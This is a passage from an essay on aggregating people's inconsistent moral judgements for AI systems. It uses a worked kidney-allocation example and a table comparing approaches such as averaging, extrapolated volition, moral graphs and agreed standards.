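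Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise accept a single score for narrow tasks without sharp moral dilemmas, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework. People usually know how to weigh cost against quality when they shop. But the researchers worry that scores learned in one context are unlikely to carry over to others.

An average over contexts is a fair summary when people usually give the same verdict in every context. If someone chooses A 95% of the time under one wording and 85% under another, the average of 90% slightly misstates the strength of their preference, but A is the right prediction under both. Nora's average of 57.5%, by contrast, describes neither of her usual reactions. An average can also be fair for rankings even when it isn't for verdicts. For example, Push ranked below Switch in both orders.

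So ordinary practice is easiest to defend for clear differences in quality, everyday trade-offs, and moral comparisons that have the same result in every context tested. It is hardest to defend for close moral trade-offs where the context changes the verdict. Even for these, an average across contexts may work well for a developer who only wants to predict what people will say, if the system's users face the same mix of contexts as the people who supplied the data.

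### One kidney and a change of mind

In one of the pairs that Keswani and colleagues repeated, Patient A has waited seven years for a kidney, has no dependent children, is of normal weight and has a 5% chance of rejecting the kidney. Patient B has waited three years, has two dependent children, is underweight and has a 2% chance of rejecting it. They are otherwise alike.

Suppose a participant, Maya, sees this pair twice in each of five sessions. She chooses A all six times in the first three sessions and B all four times in the last two. Six As and four Bs can be arranged in 210 orders, and only two of those have all the As together and all the Bs together. So her change is probably more than random variation, although a record like hers could appear by chance in a study of hundreds of people.

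| Approach | What decides the case | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Average of her answers | Six choices of A and four of B | A, narrowly |
| Her latest answers | The last two sessions | B |
| Stable judgements only | Nothing, because her answer changed | No verdict |
| Extrapolated volition | What people would want after ideal reflection | Unknown, and no verdict if their wishes diverge |
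| Reconsidered answer | Her choice after she sees that she changed her mind | Whichever patient she then chooses |
| Her reasons | Why she switched | A or B |
| Moral graph | The value that participants consider wisest here | Depends on all the participants |
| Agreed standards | The rule for allocating kidneys | Depends on the rule |
| No worse than inaction on either of her views | What happens if the system does nothing | A, B or either |

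Maya could have made the same ten choices for different reasons, and those reasons could support either patient. She may have realised that B's death would harm two children as well as B, and come to agree with the interviewee who placed "a little bit higher value on the life that is supporting other lives". That would be a good reason to follow her later answers. If she had grown tired and started looking only at the number of children, her earlier answers would be the better guide. Or she may have been thinking of her own children. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed worried that being parents biased them in this way, and hoped an AI system would be more objective.

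Once people agree on a standard, Maya's change of mind does not affect the decision. A rule that puts waiting time first selects A, and one that puts the chance of success first selects B. Her judgement would matter only when people negotiate the rule, and they may well disagree. Many of the interviewees wanted to count dependents, while others thought this unfair to people without children. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that groups who disagree can each have their own system, but that does not help here because there is only one kidney.

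The last approach in the table requires the outcome to be at least as good as inaction according to both of Maya's views. If the kidney would otherwise go to waste, giving it to either patient is presumably better than inaction on both views, so the system may choose either. If a hospital would otherwise give it to whoever has waited longest, giving it to B is worse than inaction on her earlier view, so the system must choose A. The answer therefore depends on what the hospital already does, which Maya may never have endorsed.

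Most of these approaches also treat the case as a question about Maya, although A and B are the ones who need the kidney. Only extrapolated volition, the moral graph and agreed standards give other people a say. If the decision were about her own treatment, such as whether to accept a kidney with a higher risk of rejection, there would be much stronger reason to show her that she had changed her mind and to follow her reconsidered answer.
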